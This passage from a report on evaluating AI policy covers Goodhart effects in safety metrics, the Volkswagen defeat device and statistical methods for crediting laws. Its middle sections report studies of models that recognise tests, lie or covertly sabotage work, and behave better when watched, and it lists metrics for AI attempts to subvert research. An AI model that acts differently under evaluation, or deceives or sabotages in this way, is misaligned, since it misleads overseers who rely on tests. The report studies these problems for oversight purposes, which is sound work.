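With a bar of 10, β = 4, and safety between 0 and 1, passing systems with safety 1 score 14.5 on average, and those with safety 0 score 15. Among systems that pass, a higher score now indicates lower safety, which is the strong form. As the bar keeps rising, the average safety of passing systems falls back to its level without selection.

For errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of candidates than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between metric and goal. This limit is just under half of the candidates at a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If errors instead follow a bell curve, a regulator using their rough formula could select as few as about one candidate in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99.

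### What the assumptions mean for a regulator

Most of these results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because careless developers may be more likely to have inflated scores. If the ten misjudged systems in the example all had a true safety of 1, the top ten would average 1, much worse than a random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when errors depend on the goal in this way, and the goal has no lower limit, selection can make the outcome infinitely bad.

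In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study two cases where the goal and the discrepancy are not independent. In the case they call "benign", both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. Selecting on the metric then keeps improving the goal, even as the correlation between metric and goal among top scorers falls to zero. In the other case, very large discrepancies are common and tend to go with low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when extreme discrepancies are rarer. A regulator therefore needs to know which systems get inflated scores as well as how inflated the scores are.

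One lesson is to use a metric to exclude bad systems rather than to find the best one. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a study of AI training, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso point out that capping the reward prevents the failure they describe. In the invented example, a regulator could similarly treat all scores above 9 as equal. If she picked ten of those systems at random, their average safety would be about 9.1 instead of 5.

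It is unclear how often real metrics have such dangerous errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found their scores broadly consistent with the safer kind of distribution. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues trained simulated agents on imperfect goals in small artificial environments. True performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Regulators can't easily run such checks on safety scores, because doing so requires knowing the true risk.

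### Volkswagen's emissions software

The mathematics mostly describes selection from a fixed set of candidates, but companies can also change what they submit. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen was cheating on emissions tests of its diesel cars. Volkswagen's engineers had designed software that detected when a test was under way and changed how the car ran until the test ended, as Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) recount in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*.

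To find the difference between a car's emissions under test and on the road, someone had to measure them in conditions that the software did not treat as a test. Repeating the same test, using a more accurate instrument or choosing a more honest laboratory would not have exposed the difference, because the readings could be accurate for a car under test and still reveal little about the same car on the road.

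Gasser and colleagues see the same risk in AI, where developers could deliberately build systems that behave differently when tested, or models could learn to do so without being asked. Developers can also improve test scores by accident. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had got into GPT-4's training data, which made its scores on them harder to interpret.

### Models that recognise a test

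Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports a study with OpenAI that trained models not to act covertly, for example by lying or secretly sabotaging work. Across 26 tests, the training reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4% of cases for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

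However, both models also became more likely to mention in their written reasoning that they were being tested. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Safety training was not the only cause, since the rate also rose from 2.0% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of the model in a separate experimental run that trained only capabilities.

This awareness affected behaviour. o3 took more covert actions when the researchers removed thoughts about evaluation from its reasoning, and fewer when they added such thoughts. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that on conversations representative of real use, the training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, or by about half, compared with a roughly 30-fold reduction in the tests. OpenAI warns that the two measurements are not directly comparable and gives evaluation awareness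 as one possible explanation for the difference.

A model that gets better at recognising tests could look safer without behaving any differently in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it believes are real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 8.2%. If the next version recognises 80%, the measured rate is 2.8%. A regulator would see the measured rate fall by about two-thirds, even though the model was no safer for users.

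The best recent measurement comes from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

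These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, but not whether they think about it unprompted or change their behaviour. The scores are also sensitive to the choice of questions. Using a set chosen for another model lowered them by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models.

Evaluation awareness has already limited what testers can conclude about newer models. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. The model showed awareness of being tested so often that, according to the AI publication Transformer, Apollo said low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor but acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what can be concluded from its results. Counting how often models mention being tested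 can miss some of this awareness, since Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model did not always put it into words.

However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. High awareness therefore does not prove that a model is behaving better because of the test. But it does mean that a regulator should not accept a fall in misbehaviour without evidence about awareness, and Li and colleagues recommend reporting misbehaviour and awareness together.

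### Plural metrics and expiry dates

Gasser and colleagues doubt that better tests alone can solve these problems. They propose that regulators treat every metric as something that will eventually fail, and plan for it in three ways:

- Use several metrics that constrain one another, without merging them into a single score.
- Have a standing body check whether each metric still tracks what it is supposed to measure. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, top systems with nearly identical scores, and test results that improve while real outcomes do not.
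- Give every major evaluation framework an expiry date, after which it is invalid unless somebody validates it again.

Metrics constrain each other best when cheating on one worsens the score on another. A developer can make a model refuse every dangerous request by making it refuse almost everything, but a second metric that counts refusals of harmless requests would expose this. The protection is weaker if the metrics share a flaw. For example, three tests that a model can recognise as tests equally easily could all mislead in the same direction.

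Requiring systems to pass every metric also creates more false alarms. If three independent tests each wrongly fail 5% of safe systems, about 14% of safe systems will fail at least one. Majka and El-Mhamdi think combining several proxies might reduce Goodhart effects, but leave this for future research.

For frequent harms, the standing checks are the most valuable part of the proposal. An agency could compare a fraud test with actual fraud losses every year and drop the test if the two diverged. For catastrophes, it could only compare one proxy with another. Gasser and colleagues overstate their case when they call the decay of metrics inevitable. In most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, pursuing an imperfect goal never reduced true performance from an earlier peak.

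Expiry dates are harder to reconcile with enforcement. Gasser and colleagues acknowledge that regulators want definitive thresholds. A company has to know in advance what the law requires, and a court has to be able to decide whether the company complied. If a threshold expires before officials agree on another, developers face no limit, which gives them a reason to delay the review. It would be safer to keep the old threshold in force until its replacement is ready. The law could fix the duty, such as keeping risk below a stated level, and let an agency update the test for whether developers meet it.

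Frequent replacement also breaks up the time series that analysts need to detect a trend. A regulator can continue the series by running the old and new metrics together for a year and linking them. Suppose an old risk index falls from 100 to 80, and a new one stands at 50 in the same year. Multiplying the new index by 1.6 puts it on the old scale, so if the new index falls to 40 the next year, the linked value is 64. But linking also carries over any errors in the old metric. If companies had been gaming the old index, and the true level in the overlap year was 95, the correct figure would be 76.

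### Four remedies and their costs

Regulators can also make a metric harder to game by changing who measures, when they do it, and what depends on the result.

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Training on the questions | Models that recognise tests in general | Outsiders cannot check whether the test is fair |
| Independent measurers | Developers choosing flattering methods or results | Products that behave differently under any test | Fees, and access to confidential systems |
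| Random audits | Preparation for a known date | Problems that auditors cannot detect | Some companies go unchecked each year |
| Indicators for monitoring only | Pressure to hit a target | Problems that nobody follows up | The regulator cannot enforce them |

Hidden tests are most useful alongside public ones. If public scores rise while hidden scores stay flat, developers are probably fitting their models to the public questions. However, a company denied permission to launch because it failed a hidden test will reasonably ask to see it. A regulator can publish questions after retiring them, but then has to pay for new ones.

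Independent measurement matters most where only the developer has the data, as with estimates of how far AI has automated the developer's own research. But evaluators are hard to keep independent if developers choose and pay them. Gasser and colleagues therefore recommend using several evaluators with different incentives. This costs more, and the regulator needs a rule for what to do when the evaluators disagree.

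Random audits save money but require larger penalties. Suppose breaking a rule saves a company $10 million, and the regulator audits a fifth of companies each year. If audits always find the violation, the fine must exceed $50 million to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average. If audits find only half of violations, it must exceed $100 million. Random audits also suit frequent harms better than catastrophes, since a single unaudited company could cause a disaster. Keeping the yearly audit and adding unannounced checks would be better for the few developers that the Illinois Act covers.

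Monitoring systems in ordinary use is the most direct way to deal with evaluation awareness, because it measures the behaviour that matters. However, it may require access to private conversations, and the methods are still immature. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it.

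Using such data only to decide what to investigate would weaken the incentive to manipulate them but not remove it, because investigations are costly for companies too. The regulator would also have to avoid turning a useful monitoring indicator into a legal target. When an investigation finds a violation, the regulator should base the penalty on the findings, not on the indicator that prompted the investigation.

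## How can a change be credited to a policy?

Even an indicator that nobody manipulates can improve for reasons unrelated to the policy. Suppose a state passes an audit law, and serious AI incidents then fall from 8 to 6 per million users. To credit the law with the fall, an analyst has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what the incident rate would have been without the law.

### Difference-in-differences

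A common way to credit a change to a policy is to compare places that adopted it with places that did not. *Difference-in-differences* takes the change in the group the policy covers and subtracts the change in the comparison group.

| Serious incidents per million users | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the law applies | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Elsewhere | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | −1 |

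Incidents fell by 2 per million with the law and by 1 per million without it. The law's estimated effect is therefore a reduction of 1 per million, half the fall in a before-and-after comparison.

The two groups must have *parallel trends*, meaning that incidents would have changed by the same amount in both if nobody had passed the law. They don't have to be equally safe at the start. An analyst can check whether incidents followed the same trend in both groups for several years before the law. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but not proven, since something else could change in one group in the same year as the law.

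The choice between absolute and percentage changes also matters if the groups start at different levels. Suppose the comparison group had started at 4 incidents per million and fallen to 3, while the group under the law fell from 8 to 6. The law still prevented 1 incident per million if both groups would otherwise have fallen by the same amount, but it had no effect if they would have fallen by the same percentage, because both fell by a quarter. An analyst should choose between these assumptions before she sees the results.

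### When the law affects the comparison group

The method also assumes that the law changes nothing in the comparison group. This is doubtful for frontier AI, because developers tend to sell the same model everywhere. If an audit leads a developer to fix a weakness, users in other states get the fix too.

Suppose the audit law caused half of the improvement elsewhere in the example. Without the law, incidents would have fallen only to 7.5 per million in both places, so it prevented 1.5 per million where it applies and 0.5 elsewhere. The estimate would still be 1. If developers made their products equally safe everywhere, incidents would fall to 6 per million in both groups and the estimate would be zero, no matter how many incidents the law had prevented.

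Harm can also move into the comparison group, which makes the estimate of the policy's effect too large. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies reorganise to avoid regulatory thresholds and that risks move to less visible actors. Its data are about students who drop out of university, so it argues by analogy and provides no evidence about AI companies. But the mechanism is plausible, since a criminal who finds one model harder to misuse can try another.

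Suppose incidents per million users fall from 8 to 6 where the law applies and rise from 8 to 9 elsewhere, and the rise is entirely due to misuse that moved from the first place to the second. Subtracting the change elsewhere from the change where the law applies gives a reduction of 3 per million. But if both places have the same number of users, the average across them fell only from 8 to 7.5.

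Comparing companies instead of places would avoid some of these problems. For example, an analyst could compare developers just above the Illinois Act's $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it. The analyst would have to check whether the smaller developers had copied the larger ones' safety practices or attracted customers who want fewer restrictions, since either might happen.

### Few developers and many other changes

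The number of developers limits what a comparison can show, even when AI systems have hundreds of millions of users, because a developer's change to a model changes the risk for all its users together. Suppose a law covers two of six developers, and those two improve the most. Six developers form 15 possible pairs, so if the law had no effect and every pair was equally likely to improve the most, this result would occur by chance one time in 15, or about 7%. No ranking of the six developers could give stronger evidence, and 7% is still above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

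If two laws take effect in the same month for the same companies, an analyst can estimate only their combined effect. Their separate effects are easier to estimate if the laws start a year apart, provided the first has its full effect within that year.

Companies may also change their behaviour before a law takes effect. The Illinois Act, for example, gives developers about 18 months to prepare for the first audits. Suppose their preparations reduce incidents from 10 to 8 per million, and the audits then reduce them to 6. An analyst who uses the last year before the audits as a baseline will credit the law with a reduction of 2 instead of 4. Conversely, if companies rush out risky products before the deadline, incidents in the baseline year will be unusually high and the law will look more effective than it is. A good baseline therefore starts before legislators debate the bill.

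A law that requires companies to report incidents also changes the data, but only for the group it covers. In the original example, suppose that half of all incidents become public before the law, and that the law raises this share to 80% where it applies. Reported incidents then rise from 4 to 4.8 per million there and fall from 4 to 3.5 elsewhere. The law appears to have caused 1.3 extra incidents per million, when it prevented 1. To avoid this error, an analyst needs a data source that the law does not affect, such as banks' records of fraud losses.

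### Three laws with different start dates

A *natural experiment* occurs when events outside researchers' control expose some groups to a policy earlier than others. Three laws on advanced AI might provide one because they take effect at different times.

| Date | What begins | Baseline data needed from before that date |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Incident rates inside and outside the EU; safeguard tests on the models then on sale |
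| January 2027 | Duties under New York's RAISE Act, which covers large AI developers | Incident counts from sources other than the law's own reports |
| January 2028 | Yearly independent audits in Illinois | How many serious weaknesses developers find, and how long they take to fix them |

The European date has passed, so analysts will have to build that baseline from existing records. The duties began in August 2025, a year before the enforcement powers, so a comparison of the years before and after August 2026 could show at most what enforcement added. To measure the effect of the rules as a whole, analysts would need data from before the duties began.

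Comparable data may not exist in the places being compared. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared seven jurisdictions on 15 policies that would produce evidence about AI risks, such as registering models and reporting incidents. As of February 2025, it gave the EU full credit for nine of the 15 and the United States for only one, a government institute for AI safety. An analyst may therefore find detailed European reports but no comparable American ones.

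The bigger problem is that the three laws cover many of the same companies. By 2028, the largest developers will probably be subject to both earlier laws, so an analyst may use places that already have a law as her comparison group. This comparison is biased if the earlier law is still taking effect. Suppose incidents in 2028 fall from 7 to 6 per million in Illinois because of the audits, and from 7 to 5 in New York because its older law is only now changing companies' behaviour. The difference-in-differences estimate would then wrongly be that the audits added 1 incident per million.

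A more promising approach is to use the differences between the laws. Illinois requires independent audits and New York does not, so an analyst could compare problems that the audits cover with problems that they don't, within the same company. Suppose that, after the audits begin, the typical time to fix weaknesses covered by a developer's safety framework falls from 90 days to 50, while the time to fix ordinary software bugs falls from 60 days to 50. Subtracting the 10-day fall from the 40-day fall gives an estimated effect of 30 days. This comparison doesn't require an unregulated developer, but it would exaggerate the effect if the company had moved engineers from ordinary bugs to the weaknesses that auditors examine. It also measures only a change in behaviour, so an analyst would still have to show that faster repairs prevent harm.

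For all three laws, regulators should preserve access to the models that were on sale before each date. Testing methods will improve, and a researcher in 2029 can apply a new test to a 2026 model only if someone has kept it.

### What New York City's hiring law has shown

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023, so there has been more time to study it. It also covers many employers instead of a handful of developers. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as an effort to combat discrimination in hiring, so an evaluation would have to measure discrimination as the outcome.

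The law works by requiring employers to publish audits. These report an *impact ratio*, which is a tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

Few employers published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published audits and 13 had posted the required notices to job applicants.

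The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell a violation from an exemption, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". This discretion could also make the published audits unrepresentative. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for discrimination, but an employer with a worse result might have decided that it did not have to publish.

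The published ratios are also hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. A tool might score two groups equally while the managers who read its scores favour one of them. An audit of the tool alone would miss this bias, which an audit of the whole decision could find.

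Later evidence comes from the State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, which covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting. Enforcement matters most when employers do not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. City officials had trouble identifying violations in those cases, according to a Comptroller's newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

Full compliance might not have reduced discrimination either. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that, under the city's guidance, employers do not have to act on the result of a bias audit. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still satisfy the audit requirement. The law could still help if bad publicity or the fear of a lawsuit made employers choose fairer tools, but counting audits cannot show whether that happened.

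All of this evidence concerns compliance and enforcement. An evaluation of harm could compare hiring gaps in the city and in similar labour markets, between equally qualified applicants, before and after July 2023. It would need employers' records from before that date, including records from employers that never published an audit.

The analyst would also have to allow for other changes in the law. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to recognise discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Illinois has prohibited AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026, and Connecticut has also passed a law on hiring tools, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Illinois is therefore a poor comparison group after 2025. The rest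 of New York State is a better one because the state amendment applies there as well as in the city, so its effect would cancel out if it were the same in both places. But national employers may use the same software in every office, which would again make the estimate too small.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city agency responsible for the law has also gained funding and staff and become more aggressive under a new commissioner. If discrimination fell in 2027, an analyst would need to separate the effect of the law's text from the effect of enforcing it. The timing could help, because a fall that began only after enforcement increased would suggest that the original rule had little effect on its own.

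### A model in which regulation backfires

Mathematical models cannot show what a law has done, but they can identify effects that an evaluation should look for. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies. A general developer builds an AI model with safety *s*₀, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use and raises its safety to *s*₁. Safer products earn more revenue, which the companies share. In the simplest case, with an equal split, their profits are

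general developer: ½*s*₁ − *s*₀²

specialist: ½*s*₁ − (*s*₁ − *s*₀)².

Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns. Each therefore adds 0.25, and the product's safety is 0.5. Each company earns 0.25 and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

A regulator then requires the specialist's product to have safety of at least 0.49. The general developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even without its help, so it spends nothing on safety. The specialist must supply all 0.49, at a cost of 0.2401. Its revenue is 0.245, so it makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The general developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

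Solving the same equations for other minimum levels shows how much the strength of the rule matters.

| Minimum safety for the specialist | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

A very low safety minimum changes nothing, because the general developer earns more by continuing to invest. With an equal split, minimums between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety, and higher ones increase it until the companies can no longer make a profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split that gives both companies a share, some minimum just below the unregulated level reduces safety. They also found this effect in simulations of 49,686 games in which companies chose performance as well as safety.

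Regulating both companies can have the opposite result. If the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, each adds 0.5. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each benefits from the other's spending on safety, but without regulation neither can rely on the other to keep a promise to spend more.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that safety is a single number, that costs rise with the square of the improvement, and that both companies know the rule and always obey it. They also assume that the specialist can make up for whatever the general developer leaves out. In reality, a company that adapts a chatbot for medical use may be unable to remove a dangerous flaw in the underlying model. If the company left the market as a result, the general developer would lose revenue, which gives it a reason to keep investing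 in safety.

The model still shows that safety can fall even with perfect compliance. An evaluator who checked only the specialists would find that they all met the standard of 0.49. She would also have to measure the general developer's model to find where safety had fallen. The result does not apply directly to the Illinois Act, which regulates the developers of frontier models, but it is relevant to laws that regulate only the businesses using those models.

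Simulations with language models can help choose among many possible policies, but they provide weaker evidence about effects. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) studied harms from AI in the media. For political manipulation, it considered 31 possible actions, such as requiring publishers to disclose their use of AI, which can be combined in more than 2 billion ways. A language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if a given combination were in force. A model adjusted to match ordinary people's ratings then rated how severe and widespread the harm in each story was. A program searched for combinations that scored well on reduced harm, cost and public support.

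Barnett and colleagues say that the method measures perceived reductions in harm, not actual ones. If a language model wrongly predicts that labels will stop people from sharing false stories, labels will still score well. Barnett and colleagues intend policymakers to use the method to decide which policies deserve a real evaluation, and it is suitable for that purpose.

### How much evidence should come first?

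Because attribution is difficult, researchers disagree about how much evidence governments need before they act. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argues that "highly committal policy" requires strong evidence about the risks it addresses. Its best argument is that a major law based on a misunderstanding could do more harm than good, for example by imposing large costs to prevent something unlikely while neglecting a more serious danger. The difficulty of attribution strengthens this argument, because once a law covers every large developer, there may be no comparison group left for detecting the mistake.

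They want more research on how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology, and a plan made in advance for how governments should respond to particular evidence, instead of simply waiting. People who disagree about whether AI will soon make cyberattacks much worse could still agree now on what to do if it does.

Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing, because companies hold much of it and have reasons not to share it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used calls for more research to delay regulation. This history is a reason to ask who benefits from delaying AI regulation, though it does not show that calls for more research on AI are wrong.

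Casper and colleagues' strongest point is a distinction between two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. *Process* regulation governs how they work, for example by making them document risks and report incidents. They accept that uncertainty can justify delaying substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information and usually cost less.

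The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also favour more transparency, and they suggest that a registry of capable models might help. The two sides disagree more clearly about thresholds based on computing power, which many laws use to decide which models to cover. Bommasani and colleagues say no solid evidence supports the current thresholds and want rigorous studies first. Casper and colleagues would accept an imperfect threshold for a process rule, since a mistake would mainly mean unnecessary paperwork for some companies.

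Casper and colleagues have the better argument here, provided that the rule produces evidence. New York City's hiring law is a process rule, but it produced very little evidence because employers could decide that it did not apply to them. If the law had also required employers to declare whether they used an automated tool, researchers would have had a list of users and non-users to compare.

The case for waiting for more evidence is stronger when the policy is a costly ban, but a government should wait only for evidence it could get. Tests and near misses can provide evidence that a danger is real before anyone passes a law. Proof that the law reduces harm can come only after somebody has tried it, and for catastrophes it might take centuries, so a legislature that demanded this proof first could never pass the law.

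## What research would let policymakers choose indicators?

An indicator helps a policymaker only if some possible result would change her decision, so choosing an indicator should start with that decision. In 2030, for example, Illinois legislators might have to decide whether to keep the yearly audits. A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model next week would need different evidence, and much sooner.

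### How much is an indicator worth?

The *value of information* is how much learning something before making a decision improves the outcome, on average. Suppose a policy costs 1.2 units and has a 50% chance of preventing 2 units of harm and a 50% chance of doing nothing. On average it prevents 1 unit of harm, which is less than it costs, so the government does not adopt it.

The government then gets an indicator, perhaps from a pilot scheme, that is right 80% of the time whether or not the policy works.

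1. Half of the time the result is favourable. The policy then has an 80% chance of working and prevents 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units on average. The government adopts it and gains 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 units.
2. The other half of the time the result is unfavourable. The government rejects the policy, as it would have done anyway, and gains nothing.
3. The indicator is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 units.

An indicator that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. Even after a favourable result, the policy would prevent only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units on average, which equals its cost, so the government has no reason to change its decision. Above 60%, an indicator with accuracy *a* is worth *a* − 0.6 units, up to 0.4 for a perfect one. If a unit is $1 billion, the government should pay up to $200 million for the 80% indicator.

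The kind of error matters too. Suppose one indicator approves every policy that works and 40% of those that don't, while another rejects every policy that doesn't work and 40% of those that do. Both are right 80% of the time, but the first is worth 0.16 units and the second 0.24, because adopting a useless policy wastes 1.2 units and rejecting a useful one forgoes only 0.8.

The same indicator can also be worth less for a different decision. If the policy cost only 0.5 units, the government would adopt it even without evidence. The original 80% indicator would then be worth 0.05 units, because it would help only by occasionally leading the government to reject a policy that was not worth its cost.

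### Which short-run questions would change people's minds?

For catastrophic risks, there are no agreed probabilities to put into such a calculation. In a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find early events that would at least change people's estimates of the risk (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*).

Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of forecasting. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate a lot. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of these events, with the estimated risk after each one. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, with precise rules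 for deciding whether each event had happened.

Eight superforecasters judged how informative the questions were. The main score is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. If *p* is the probability of extinction, the uncertainty is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is highest when *p* is 50% and zero when the person is certain. A question scores well if its answer could change *p* substantially and neither answer is certain in advance.

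McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that will be settled by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (*p* = 0.025). They were 11 times as informative among later questions, but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the researchers had already filtered their own questions but chose the others for popularity.

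Even the best questions removed little of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and the experts often valued different ones.

| Event | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of voting, banking, travel or similar activities by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Small groups could make a pathogen capable of causing extinction (expert view by 2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
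| High AI investment and poor safety indicators by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No highly capable AI passes tests of alignment by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

If these differences are real, an indicator that would persuade one legislator might not persuade another. But only 11 experts supplied scores, and nearly all the experts were worried about AI while the superforecasters were sceptical. The study therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from that of being worried. Forecasters also struggled with the task, and some initially gave probabilities that contradicted one another. McCaslin and colleagues add that there is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately over such long periods.

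The highest-scoring question, at 6.34% for the superforecasters, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and people would respond ineffectively. The answer would be very informative, but it would come too late for a policy meant to prevent the deaths.

The score also measures how much an answer changes beliefs, not whether it improves decisions. In the invented example, the 60% indicator removes about 2.9% of the uncertainty about whether the policy works. That would have ranked it third among the 23 questions, even though it would not improve the government's decision. The study is therefore more useful for finding candidate indicators than for choosing between them. Choosing also requires asking what a government would do differently after each answer.

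### Six criteria for choosing

An indicator can improve a policy decision only if it is related to harm, responds to the policy, and is available in time. It also has to remain reliable when people try to game it, be worth its cost, and cover the harm in question. The ratings below are judgements about the main candidates, based on the evidence for each.

| Indicator | Link to harm | Response to policy | Timeliness | Resistance to gaming | Cost | Coverage |
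|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy scores | Weak | Fast, but may reflect only paperwork | Before release | Low | Low | Wide, but shallow |
| Model tests | Moderate, and uncertain outside the test | Good for safeguards, poor for capability | Before release | Low if models recognise tests | Medium | Only the harms tested |
| Incident rates | Strong for frequent harms, weak for catastrophes | Good if reporting stays constant | After harm | Medium | Medium | Only what people notice and report |
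| Near misses | Potentially strong if the causes match | Good if detection stays constant | Before the worst harm | Medium | High | Only routes that have nearly led to disaster |
| Modelled risk | Direct in theory, untested in practice | Only if the model includes the safeguard | Before release | Low if developers choose the assumptions | High | Only the scenarios modelled |

A policymaker using these ratings should first exclude any indicator that fails on harm, response or timing for her decision, then compare the rest on cost and coverage. Averaging the ratings would be a mistake, because an indicator that does not respond to the policy is useless for evaluating it, however well it does on everything else.

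The best indicator can depend on the decision. For a vote on renewing a fraud law, the rate of fraud losses is the obvious choice. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release can't wait for incidents, so she has to use tests of the model and its safeguards. Near misses might be the most informative indicator for the Illinois vote in 2030, but only if somebody starts recording them consistently before the audits begin.

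### A worked proposal for AI research and development

The automation of AI research shows how these criteria apply to a risk that is hard to observe from outside. AI systems are doing more of the work of developing other AI systems. This could speed up progress on dangerous capabilities, safety research or both, and it could leave fewer people who understand what a company is building. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking this automation.

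Their central concept is the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Oversight means understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. The gap can grow even if staff review as much as before, because AI may produce more work, make more mistakes or take more important decisions.

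| Metric | Feasibility | Who should act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | High | Companies |
| Experiments comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Companies |
| How often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Not assigned |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Not assigned |
| Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Not assigned |
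| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Companies; outside researchers design surveys |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | Companies; governments; outside researchers design surveys |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Companies; outside researchers build software |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Companies |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Low to moderate | Companies; governments |
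| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Companies; outside researchers estimate headcount |
| How companies divide their computing power | Moderate to high | Companies; governments; outside researchers estimate it |
| Computing's share of research spending | High | Companies; governments |
| What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Companies |

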